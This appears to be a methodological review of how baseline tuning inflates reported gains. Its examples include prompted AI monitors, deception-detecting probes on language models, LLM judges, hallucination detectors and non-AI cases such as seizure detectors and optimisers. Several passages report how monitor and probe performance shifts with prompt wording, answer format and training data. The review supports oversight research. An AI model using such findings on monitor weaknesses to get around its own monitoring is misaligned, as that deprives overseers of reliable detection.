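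Partial AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the transcripts, so a lower threshold can't explain the gains that Storf and colleagues found. The answer format can still affect partial AUROC. On their synthetic transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a partial AUROC of about 0.27 when it answered yes or no, 0.495 when they averaged five such answers, and 0.905 when it gave a score from 1 to 10.

Part of that difference comes from the measure itself. For example, a yes-or-no monitor that catches every bad transcript and flags 30% of harmless ones has an AUROC of 0.85. Its partial AUROC for false-positive rates up to 0.20 is only 0.33, because it has no setting that produces fewer false alarms.

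### Prompts for other language-model judges

Prompted monitors are one kind of language-model judge, which researchers also use to grade chatbots and count harmful responses. The largest tuning experiment on judges is in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025). The judges had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. The experiment searched 4,480 configurations, which combined 80 prompts, seven models, four temperatures (how random the model's output is) and the choice of whether to show each pair of answers in both orders. Testing every configuration on 400 comparisons, and only the better ones on more, kept the cost to about $2,000.

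The judge's agreement with people varied widely even when the model stayed the same. Among the top 100 configurations, the answer format mattered almost as much as the model. Asking the judge for an explanation made it perform worse, which many researchers writing a baseline prompt would not expect.

But the tuned judges seem no better than judges with a sensible default prompt. On test data, the best small, medium and large judges agreed with people 45%, 47% and 49% of the time. In a separate experiment by Salinas and colleagues on the same collection of human votes, Qwen2.5 models of comparable sizes with a default prompt agreed with people 45%, 48% and 50% of the time. The two experiments used different samples, so small differences mean little. Still, a wide spread among configurations doesn't imply that a particular untuned baseline is bad, since its prompt may already be good.

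Other studies measure how often rewording changes a verdict. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and used each one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Depending on the prompt, the judge rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful. Across the six models tested, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 percentage points. Most of the variation came from surface wording. One set of phrasings, which in some versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", gave higher rates across all four prompt designs, so the wording seems to have made the judge stricter.

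That would be a change of criterion, but Zhang had no correct labels to check whether any prompt also detected harm better. Rates for copyright requests moved by up to 39.6 points, while rates for every other category moved by at most 5.4.

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so some changes of verdict are not caused by rewording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) subtracted this noise for 25 judges. Rewording reduced exact agreement by a further 0.181 when the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, but by only 0.034 to 0.057 on three tasks with two possible answers. Merging the five ratings into two removed 59% of the coherence effect.

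These losses of agreement don't necessarily lower AUROC. If a reworded prompt adds one point to every score, exact agreement drops to zero, but the ranking, and therefore AUROC, stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues deliberately measured stability without accuracy, so a judge that gives the same wrong answers under both wordings gets a perfect stability score.

Two other experiments found similar effects. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a second prompt template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but 20 cases are too few to give a reliable rate. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), moving the exceptions in a safety policy to the front, without changing their content, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, not counting flips from the judges' ordinary inconsistency.

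*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) offers some evidence on the other side, although it studied models that answer questions, not monitors. When people graded a model's answers under 12 prompt templates, accuracy hardly varied between templates. Some apparent sensitivity to prompts may therefore come from grading software that fails to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format. A prompted monitor faces the same risk. Storf and colleagues assigned a score of 5 whenever they couldn't extract one from the output, so a prompt that produced badly formatted answers would perform worse however well the model had understood the transcript.

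### What matters in a probe

The training data can affect a probe's performance far more than the settings that researchers usually tune. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether the model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive before it read factual statements. The researchers varied the pair of instructions, the statements, the layer and the tokens that the probe read, and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

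| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the search space. The researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 on Gemma, and including early layers might have made the choice of layer look more important.

Tuning produced only a modest real gain when the researchers had to choose one probe for all ten deception datasets. The default pair of instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the new pair that did best on 150 validation examples raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each dataset, after seeing the results on that dataset, raised the average to 0.797. Choosing this way somewhat inflates the score, so a team that compared 0.797 with the default probe's average would overstate its gain.

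Labelled data made a much bigger difference. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each test dataset, AUROC reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So a comparison could still be very unfair if both methods get the same number of trials but only one can learn from examples of the target behaviour.

Which tokens a probe reads can also matter more than their table suggests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) started from an earlier truth probe that scored 0.628 on lies told by models playing a character. With no other change, the probe improved markedly when it read the token that ends the model's turn instead of the last token of the statement. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a probe that detects when agents encode information achieved only 37% to 76% of the available AUROC when it used the last token alone. Averaging over tokens or taking a high percentile worked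 better.

The best pooling rule, like the best regularisation strength, can differ between closely related probes. Tillman and Mossing found that taking the maximum over tokens was crucial for probes on sparse autoencoder features but made probes on raw activations worse. Using the same rule for both would therefore put one of them at a disadvantage, even though the comparison would look fair.

Random seeds seem to matter less. In *MIRAGE*, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.006. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 seeds. If those probes varied as little across seeds, keeping the best seed would add at most about 0.015.

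Regularisation can have a small effect too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 for probes with and without it, but these scores are so close to perfect that changing any setting could hardly have improved them.

*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) compares probes with a simpler baseline for checking the actions of agents that manage computer networks. It used the same default regularisation for all of them. Refitting them at seven regularisation strengths changed the baseline's average AUROC by less than 0.01, while the probes improved with stronger regularisation. The probes beat the baseline at every strength, and the shared default had understated their advantage. This check covers only one setting, but it shows that skipping tuning can also hurt the new method's results.

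### The skill of the person tuning

*Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured how much results depend on who does the tuning. In the experiment, 31 people were asked to tune the same image-recognition network for up to two hours. Everyone had the same data, hardware, random seed and 15 adjustable settings. The correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60, and more experienced people needed fewer trials to reach a given accuracy. Even among those with more than nine months of experience, results differed by as much as 5 percentage points.

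The experiment had only 31 participants and one network, so the exact figures may not carry over to monitors. But it shows that ten trials can help one person more than another, which matters when a team knows its own monitor well and has barely used the baseline. Anand and colleagues recommended that researchers put equal effort into tuning the baseline and publish the settings they used for it. Their results also suggest that people working with an unfamiliar method may benefit from starting with the default values for the optional settings. Everyone who did so finished above 50% accuracy, while the novices tended to change those settings straight away, often by guessing.

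## Published gains re-run against better-tuned baselines

Rerunning a comparison with a better baseline directly tests whether a published gain depended on a weak one. Researchers have done this for probes, seizure detectors, hallucination detectors and several other kinds of machine learning. Many of the gains shrank or vanished, though poor tuning was only sometimes the reason.

### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

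The case closest to monitoring concerns sparse autoencoders. A single number in a language model's activations rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is trained to encode each token's activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are nonzero, and to reconstruct the activation accurately from that list. This training leads many features to track recognisable things, such as mentions of living rooms or basketball teams.

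A probe can read these features instead of the raw activations. If one feature already tracks dangerous pathogens, a probe for bioweapons requests has less to learn, and a person can see what the probe relies on.

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes on dictionary learning features with probes on raw activations, using harmful and harmless prompts related to bioweapons. They described the results, reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, as preliminary. On synthetic prompts, the feature probes did about as well as the raw-activation probes, or perhaps slightly better. On a dataset of human prompts, the raw-activation probes did better. The feature probes had a clearer lead on prompts in other languages or in encodings such as base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90.

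They did tune the baseline, choosing a regularisation strength for each kind of probe on the same validation set. But they also found three choices that made a big difference to the feature probes. The first was to mark who was speaking the same way as in the language model's training, which also helped the raw probes. The second was to train the autoencoder on extra biology text, a step with no counterpart for raw probes. The third was max-pooling, which keeps each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

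Bricken and colleagues max-pooled both the features and the raw activations, but Tillman and Mossing found that max-pooling helps features and hurts raw activations. A likely reason is that the highest value of a pathogen feature shows whether the prompt mentions a pathogen, while the highest value of one raw coordinate means very little. Bricken and colleagues themselves suggested that learned token weights might improve both kinds of probe.

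### Adding a new method to a toolkit

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder probes on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a message is spam. They read the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For each autoencoder probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those features. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. They tried ten hyperparameter values for every method and kept the one with the highest validation AUROC.

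Their main test measures how much a new method adds to a toolkit that a practitioner already has. Let P be the set of baseline methods, and let T(P) be the test AUROC of whichever method in P has the highest validation AUROC. The value of the new method is then

T(P with the new method added) − T(P)

For example, suppose the best baseline on a dataset scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data. If an autoencoder probe scores 0.92 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, the practitioner switches to it and loses 0.01 on test data. If the probe scores only 0.90 on validation data, the practitioner keeps the baseline and gains nothing, even if the probe would have scored 0.93 on test data.

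The test credits a new method only for gains that someone could obtain without looking at the test set. But each added probe is another chance to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this could count against the autoencoder probes, since they added several at once. So they also compared the best autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and the autoencoder probe still did worse on average.

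With plenty of balanced training data, the toolkit picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected the features to help more under difficult conditions, so they cut the number of training examples to as few as two and made one class much rarer than the other. The toolkit then chose autoencoder probes on as many as 40 datasets, but performance again did not improve on average. When they corrupted the training labels or changed the kind of text between training and testing, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared a single autoencoder probe with logistic regression, which did better.

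One of the changes was translation, where Bricken and colleagues had found their clearest advantage. A feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Kantamneni and colleagues used publicly released autoencoders, while Bricken and colleagues had trained theirs on extra text from the subject they were testing.

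The re-test also had small imbalances. The researchers worked at layer 20 because the baselines did best there, but an autoencoder probe might have done better at another layer. They also used average test scores to help decide which autoencoders to include, which favored the autoencoders.

### Pooling on one side only

So far, every probe in the re-test had read only the last token, whereas Bricken and colleagues had pooled over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues next tried pooling on 60 of their datasets, chosen at random. For the raw activations they replaced max-pooling with attention pooling, which learns two lists of weights, q and v. The score is the sum over all tokens t of

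aₜ · (v·xₜ)

where xₜ is the activation at token t, and the weights aₜ are larger for tokens with a higher q·xₜ and add up to 1. So q learns where to look in the text, and v learns what to look for there.

| Autoencoder probes read | Baselines read | Share of datasets where autoencoder probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

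A team that stopped at the second row could have reported that pooling made autoencoder probes about nine times as likely to win. More than half of those wins disappeared once the baseline also used the whole text. In the second row, the baseline search was limited to last-token probes, and more trials of those would not have closed the gap.

The percentages reflect small counts. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so the published rates probably leave out some of the 60, perhaps because of ties. On at least ten of the 60, the ordinary last-token probe already scored 0.99 or higher, so another probe could do almost no better. In the final comparison, the baseline also used learned attention pooling, while the autoencoder probes used only max pooling. The rate might have been different if both had used attention pooling.

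Kantamneni and colleagues came close to making a similar mistake. They were looking for uses of autoencoder features beyond accuracy, and found one that flagged ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, including many that the dataset labels as grammatical. This looked like a special strength of autoencoders until they tried logistic regression on the raw activations, which also exposed the bad labels. The feature kept some of its advantage, doing considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences when they took the majority verdict of three language models as the correct label.

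### More work on the new probes

A fair comparison may also require more tuning of the autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that further work on them might reverse the result. They cite another team whose probes beat the baselines on safety-related datasets after the team pooled over tokens, used every feature and reduced each one to on or off. However, that team compared its probes only with baselines that read a single token. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own pooled experiments, reducing features to on or off made the probes worse.

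Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, later reported results more favourable to autoencoders. They trained probes on the activations of a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. With enough training examples, max-pooled probes on an autoencoder with 512,000 features generally beat probes on raw activations. Film reviews were an exception when examples were scarce, probably because the last token carried most of the relevant information. The autoencoder had no special training on the tasks, so extra data on the subject can't explain its success.

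They tuned regularisation separately for each kind of probe and, for the raw activations, tried the last token, the maximum and an average over tokens. They did not try attention pooling, which had more than halved the autoencoder's win rate in the earlier study. Their result is therefore open to the same objection as the middle row of the table, although their data can't show how much a stronger baseline would have reduced the gain. The autoencoder probes also generalised worse than last-token probes in two of four tests that changed the language or format.

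Tillman and Mossing's other baseline was a prompted monitor. They describe their estimates of its performance as probably pessimistic, because they put little effort into its prompt and didn't let the model reason before it answered. They did avoid the problem of a bare yes-or-no verdict by scoring each passage on how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No". Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't help, and tended to hurt performance on harassment and violence. Their finding that probes can beat prompting with enough training data may well be right, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how a well-written prompt would perform.

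Either side can always respond to the other with another improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that baselines should get as much effort as the new probes. On the evidence so far, autoencoder features help on some tasks, but less than they appeared to in studies that gave the raw probes fewer options.

### A seizure detector with two separate problems

A recent dispute about seizure detection involves nearly the same set-up as AI monitoring. A large pretrained network processes recordings of brain activity, and a small probe on the network's outputs detects seizures. Dani and Liebe reported in 2026 that an extra training step greatly improved such probes. The step takes little compute and updates the network's last block on unlabelled recordings from the target dataset. On CHB-MIT, a public collection of seizure recordings, it raised AUROC (here multiplied by 100) from 46.9 to 83.1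 for a network called BIOT and from 54.1 to 83.7 for one called CBraMod.

Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, ran the released code and wrote their own version of it. They found two faults:

- The extra training step loaded the pretrained network only if the user filled in a setting that none of the supplied files filled in. By default, the code therefore compared a pretrained network with a randomly initialised one that had received the extra training.
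- The probe for CBraMod read a final layer meant for reconstructing the input instead of the network's main output. It also left dropout on, which randomly switches off parts of the network and normally runs only during training.

With both faults fixed, the gain was −0.6 points for BIOT (95% interval −3.8 to 2.6) and 0.01 points for CBraMod. Johny and Sankoorikal had not yet tuned anything; they trained every probe with one fixed recipe.

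The random network had looked good because of the particular two patients who made up the test set. On those two, a probe on random BIOT features scored 90.1, against 55.0 for the pretrained network. The advantage disappeared when the researchers rotated which patients they tested on. For CBraMod, the second fault had badly lowered the baseline's score. When read correctly, the network scored 92.0 without any extra training, above the 83.7 that Dani and Liebe had reported with extra training.

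The faults explain the BIOT result better than the CBraMod result. With its default settings, the released code gave a gain of 34 to 36 points for BIOT, close to the published figure, but only about 6 points for CBraMod. Johny and Sankoorikal found no configuration that reproduced the whole published table.

Tuning mattered for a different set of gains, which appeared after the repairs. Johny and Sankoorikal tested the corrected method on several patient splits and a second dataset, Siena. They still trained each probe with one learning rate for ten passes over the data, and BIOT now gained up to 9.2 points. They then gave the probes with and without the extra training the same search over 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a form of regularisation), with up to 500 passes.

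| BIOT test | Gain with the fixed recipe | Gain after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, rotating patients | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| Siena, rotating patients | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| Siena with filtered signals | 4.1 | −0.1 |
| CHB-MIT, original split, inputs scaled as in pretraining | 8.8 | 0.6 |

Two longer versions of the extra training step gained 21.1 and 21.5 points on Siena with the fixed recipe. With equal tuning, they gained 2.4 and 3.1 points.

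The fixed-recipe comparison was misleading even though both sides had the same recipe and one trial each. The recipe left the probes badly under-trained, and the extra step happened to make the features easier to learn from quickly. Tuning raised the unmodified BIOT network's score on Siena from 51.3, barely better than guessing, to 73.6. A control experiment also supports this explanation, because extra training on random noise instead of brain recordings produced 7.6 points of the 9.2-point gain under the fixed recipe.

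The tuned results don't rule out a small benefit. Across 18 related comparisons, the effect ranged from −1.1 to 5.7 points. The researchers showed that it was within 3 points of zero in 12 of them, but the other six were too uncertain to tell. The tuning search may also have been too narrow, because 85.5% of the winning configurations were at the edge of the search range.

### Hallucination detectors and the wrong kind of repair

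Hallucination detectors try to flag a language model's false statements, often from its activations or from how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Recent re-evaluations have found large drops in their performance, mainly for reasons other than under-tuned baselines.

*ROUGE* measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Many papers on hallucination detection use it to decide which answers count as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-based labels with those from a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. In a sample of 200 answers that included many on which the two methods disagreed, the language model's labels matched human judgements much more closely.

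The detectors stayed the same, so tuning cannot explain the change in their scores. The largest drop was for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. On one set of questions answered by the model Mistral, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, measured against the lower score; measured against the original score, it is 31%. Several other detectors improved under the new labels. Answers of more than 100 tokens almost always fell below the overlap threshold, whether or not they were true, so the old labels raised the score of any detector that responded to length.

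*The Illusion of Progress* also adds simple baselines that use nothing but length. The researchers had each model answer every question ten times and took either the average length or the standard deviation of the lengths. They also tried the length of a single answer. These are average AUROCs over three sets of questions, with the language model's labels:

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
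| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Average length beat four of the five detectors on Mistral but only one on Llama. The spread of lengths was the best length rule on Llama and the worst on Mistral. The best detector on each model beat all three rules. So papers in this area should include length as a baseline, but these results don't make the detectors pointless. Someone who reported only the best length rule for each model would be tuning the baseline on the test data.

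*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors and also found that in four of its six datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these datasets, simply comparing the wording of the two answers, without access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. A detector with a similar score there may have detected only differences in phrasing.

The other two datasets had no such giveaway. On one, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. On the other, two probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91, while the methods that used no labels stayed near chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's new probe scored only 0.004 higher than the other, which dates from 2023. The flawed datasets had hidden how well the older probe worked.

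A re-evaluation like this can also be unfair to the methods it tests. Hussain and Kantarcioglu rewrote at least one of the older detectors themselves, and its inventors might have got better results from it. The methods also had different access to labelled data, which mattered far more than ordinary tuning in Natarajan and colleagues' deception experiments.

### Image classifiers, optimisers and faster code

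The clearest evidence that researchers tune their own methods and neglect the baseline comes from image classification. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz et al., 2021) re-tested eight published methods for learning from small sets of images. Each method and the standard baseline got the same number of tuning trials, between 100 and 250, on each of six datasets. The tuned baseline had a higher average accuracy than seven of the eight methods.

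For three of the methods, the results could be compared with those in the original papers. The leads in this table are approximate because they come partly from rounded differences.

| Method | Change in baseline after retuning | Change in method after retuning | Method's lead, published → retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep hybrid networks | about +12 points | about −0.5 | about +8 → −4 |
| Harmonic networks | about +6 | about −2 | about +6 → −2 |
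| Full convolution | about +18 | about +5 | about +5 → −8 |

Retuning helped the baselines at least three times as much as it helped the new methods. If the original teams had tuned both equally well, the gains should have been similar. Part of the change may have other causes, because the original papers used different random samples of images and trained the networks somewhat differently. But when Brigato and colleagues varied only the learning rate and weight decay on one dataset, typical default values gave about 46% accuracy and the best values about 58%, a gap as large as the first one in the table. One method, harmonic networks, kept an advantage. It lost to the baseline on the dataset in the table but beat it on four others, and its average over all six was 0.8 points higher.

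New optimisers for language models often come with claims that they train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that a better learning rate alone could make AdamW up to twice as fast in a set-up that at least five earlier papers had used. A new optimiser could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW in that set-up even if it were no faster than a well-tuned AdamW.

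Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals one setting at a time until the results stopped improving, and found no speed-up over AdamW above 1.4 times. The best optimisers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters, so poor tuning doesn't explain all of the gap between the claimed speed-ups and what a developer of large models would see. As with probes, good settings did not carry over between similar methods. The optimiser Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

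*AutoTuneBench* reports that the same piece of code ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft but 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline. The fair baseline was therefore about 5.2 times as fast as the draft, so most of the 10.6-fold speed-up came from the draft being slow. A weak baseline can't inflate a monitor's AUROC by as large a ratio, because AUROC can't exceed 1, while speed has no such limit.

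### What a re-run leaves open

Two careful re-runs can disagree. Another team benchmarked optimisers at the same time as Wen and colleagues and ranked two refinements of AdamW above Muon, which did much better in Wen's tests. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the other team's smaller batches of training data. In the larger experiments, the other team also used lower learning rates, some carried over from smaller models without further tuning. Both teams tried to compare the optimisers fairly, but their conclusions still depended on their hardware and the ranges they searched.

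People who re-run a study may also prefer one result over another. A sceptic may be tempted to stop tuning when the baseline catches up, since a re-run that overturns a result attracts more attention than one that confirms it. People re-running a study also make many of their choices after seeing the first results. Johny and Sankoorikal, for example, disclose that they chose their corrected probe and added the larger tuning searches after seeing earlier results.

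A gain can also vanish because the task is too easy. In one experiment in *AutoTuneBench*, software agents tuned code with and without extra information about its performance. Both groups ended up within 0.5% of each other because almost any competent first attempt reached the hardware's limit. The same can happen with probes on datasets where the baseline scores 0.99. A tie on such data is weak evidence about harder cases, where a new monitor would be most useful.

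None of these re-runs took a published comparison between a probe and a prompted monitor and improved the prompt, which is a large gap for AI monitoring. The prompt experiments by Storf and colleagues suggest that improving the prompt could matter a lot on some tasks, but they did not re-test anyone's claim.

These cases also can't show how often published gains would disappear. Researchers are more likely to re-run a result that already looks doubtful, and more likely to publish the re-run if the result fails. Suppose that 20 of 100 published gains would vanish in a fair comparison. If researchers re-ran half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80, they would re-run 18 papers and see 10 gains vanish. The failure rate would look like 56% when it was really 20%. To estimate how common untuned baselines are, surveys need to choose papers without regard to how suspicious their results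 look.

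## Surveys of how papers tune and report their baselines

Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, searched two databases for research that uses deep learning to predict or locate faults in software. They kept the 56 papers that had appeared at eight leading conferences between 2019 and 2022, regardless of the papers' results. For each paper, they recorded which of 21 items it documented, and they checked the code repository if the paper linked to one. They assessed three of the items about tuning twice, once for the proposed model and once for the baselines.

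| What the papers documented | For the proposed model | For the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Any discussion of tuning | 73% | 22% |
| The range of settings searched | 25% | 6% |
| The best settings found | 7% | 0% |

Of the papers, 78% said nothing about tuning the baselines, 94% gave no search range for them, and none gave the baselines' best settings. The last figure is weak evidence of unequal effort, because only four papers gave the best settings even for their own model. The first row is stronger evidence, because at least half of the papers discussed tuning their own model but not the baselines.

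The code had similar gaps. Of the 36 papers with a working repository, 35 included code for the proposed model, but only a quarter included code for the baselines and only five included code for tuning. Some papers described a systematic search, but their repositories contained only fixed settings, so the tuning can be as hard to check as if the papers had not mentioned it.

### What silence can mean

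Mukhtar and colleagues say they can't know whether the baselines were properly tuned. *Evaluating Predictive Models of Student Success* (2018) lists three explanations for a paper that doesn't mention tuning. The researchers may have used default settings, tuned by hand without reporting it, or used software that tunes automatically. Of the 87 papers it surveyed, 20 didn't mention tuning and nine described only manual tuning that nobody could repeat.

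If a paper doesn't mention tuning its baselines, that is still some evidence that they weren't tuned. Tuning several deep learning baselines on several datasets can take weeks, and Mukhtar and colleagues find it surprising that anyone would do so much work and not report it. This argument is weaker for baselines that are quick to tune. A researcher who spent an afternoon trying five prompts for a prompted monitor might well not mention it.

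Asking researchers directly gives a more favourable picture. *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020* covered authors at two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents typically had about four baselines, and most said they had tuned them. But the response rate was only 35.6% at NeurIPS and 48.6% at ICLR. If, for example, 70% of the NeurIPS respondents reported tuning their baselines, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 25% to 89%, depending on what the non-respondents did. People who tuned their baselines carefully may also have been more willing to answer.

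A yes to that question also doesn't show that the effort was equal. Almost half of those who tuned their models did so by hand, and a typical search covered fewer than 50 configurations. A team could try 40 configurations of its own model and three of the baseline, and still truthfully say that it tuned both.

Papers rarely report enough to show whether a new method and its baselines were tuned equally. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a natural language processing conference. They found that 74% reported the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% reported how many trials it took to find them and 8% reported the range of values searched.

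### Weak baselines and large claims

Other surveys assess whether the comparisons are fair. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. They searched the publications of 258 researchers and the papers that cited two key works, and found 82 papers that compared speed or amount of computation with a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed to do better than the standard method, and 60 of those (79%) used a weak baseline.

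A baseline counted as weak if the comparison broke either of two rules. The first is that the methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. Standard solvers can run faster at a lower resolution, so timing a rough machine learning solver against a standard solver set to high precision is misleading. The second is that the baseline must be a standard method that is efficient for the problem. Thirty-five papers were rated as breaking only the first rule, and 25 as using an inefficient method as the baseline.

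Neither rule mentions tuning, but the first is nearly a rule about tuning, because resolution is one of a solver's settings. These teams often left it at the value they had used to generate accurate training data. A similar mistake in monitoring would be to compare a probe's compute use with a large prompted monitor's when a much smaller prompted monitor could match the probe's accuracy. The 25 papers with inefficient methods mostly have a different problem, which is choosing a weak kind of baseline.

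Papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements, as one would expect if weak baselines inflate gains. But the same two researchers rated the papers and could see the results while rating them. They also put most of their replication effort into highly cited papers, so they were more likely to find faults in those. However, they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, so the true share could be higher than 79%.

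The rate differs a lot between fields. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) applies nearly the same definition to research on designing efficient structures. Only 8 of 28 speed claims failed (29%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 49%), all because they compared results of unequal quality. None failed for using an inefficient solver, but many papers gave too little detail to judge this. Those cases counted as passes, so the true failure rate may be higher.

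McGreivy and Hakim also looked for missing comparisons. They took a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a technique known to be slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. Only 8% of these papers mentioned relative speed or compute use in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver. This gap is partly due to selection, because the review included those 76 papers for making such a comparison. The fact that only seven of the 60 mentioned it anywhere is stronger evidence of omission. If researchers also tend to leave out weak points in their own experiments, untuned baselines will be more common in papers that don't mention baseline tuning.

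### The same methods in other people's papers

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews methods descended from SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of a rare class to balance a training set. Of 69 studies proposing a method, 68 ranked their own as the best overall, although 41 of those reported some exception. Whenever a later study included an earlier winner, it ranked that method below its own.

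New methods should often beat old ones if a field is making progress, so a high win rate doesn't prove bias. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the same pairs of methods across papers. The methods clean up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. For each pair, the study compares the result in the paper that introduced the newer method with results from later papers whose authors had invented neither.

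| Unit counted | Newer method wins in its own paper | Newer method wins in later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate analyses within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Ties count as half a win. The newer methods still won more than half the time when other researchers tested them, so some of the progress was real. But Buchka and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals, because the same methods and papers appear in many of the comparisons. They also didn't search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced which methods.

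When a method does worse outside the paper that introduced it, unequal tuning is one possible reason, but the choice of data may matter more. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* reports an experiment with two pairs of methods, one for sorting cancers into subtypes and one for finding genes whose activity differs between groups. The researchers tested each method with the datasets, rival methods and measures from the paper that introduced the other method in its pair. Three of the four methods did worse. One of the gene methods ranked first in 13 of the 15 settings in its own paper but below all its rivals in 17 of the 24 settings from the other.

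The researchers then swapped one part of the study design at a time. For both pairs, changing the data had the largest effect. For the gene methods, changing the competing methods didn't change the rankings much, although the two papers had some of those methods in common. The experiment covered only four methods, so it can't show what usually causes such drops. The researchers also knew the methods less well than the inventors did, so some of the drop may come from poor settings on the new data.

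The experiment turned up a baseline with inconsistent settings. Both cancer papers compared against the same older method but used different settings for it, including 10 iterations in one paper and 30 in the other. The two versions performed considerably differently, though neither was consistently better, so readers can't judge how strong a baseline was from its name.

### A control that allows only tuning

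*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, October 2026) offers evidence against the view that published gains come mostly from tuning. In the study, AI coding agents tried to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Each agent had 12 hours and eight GPUs, and a separate agent scored the results on test data that the coding agent had never seen. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the starting models by an average of 10.4%.

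The starting models may have been badly tuned. Zhong and colleagues checked the source papers and found that 10 of the 20 models had been tuned, seven through an explicit search. The papers gave only fixed settings for the other 10.

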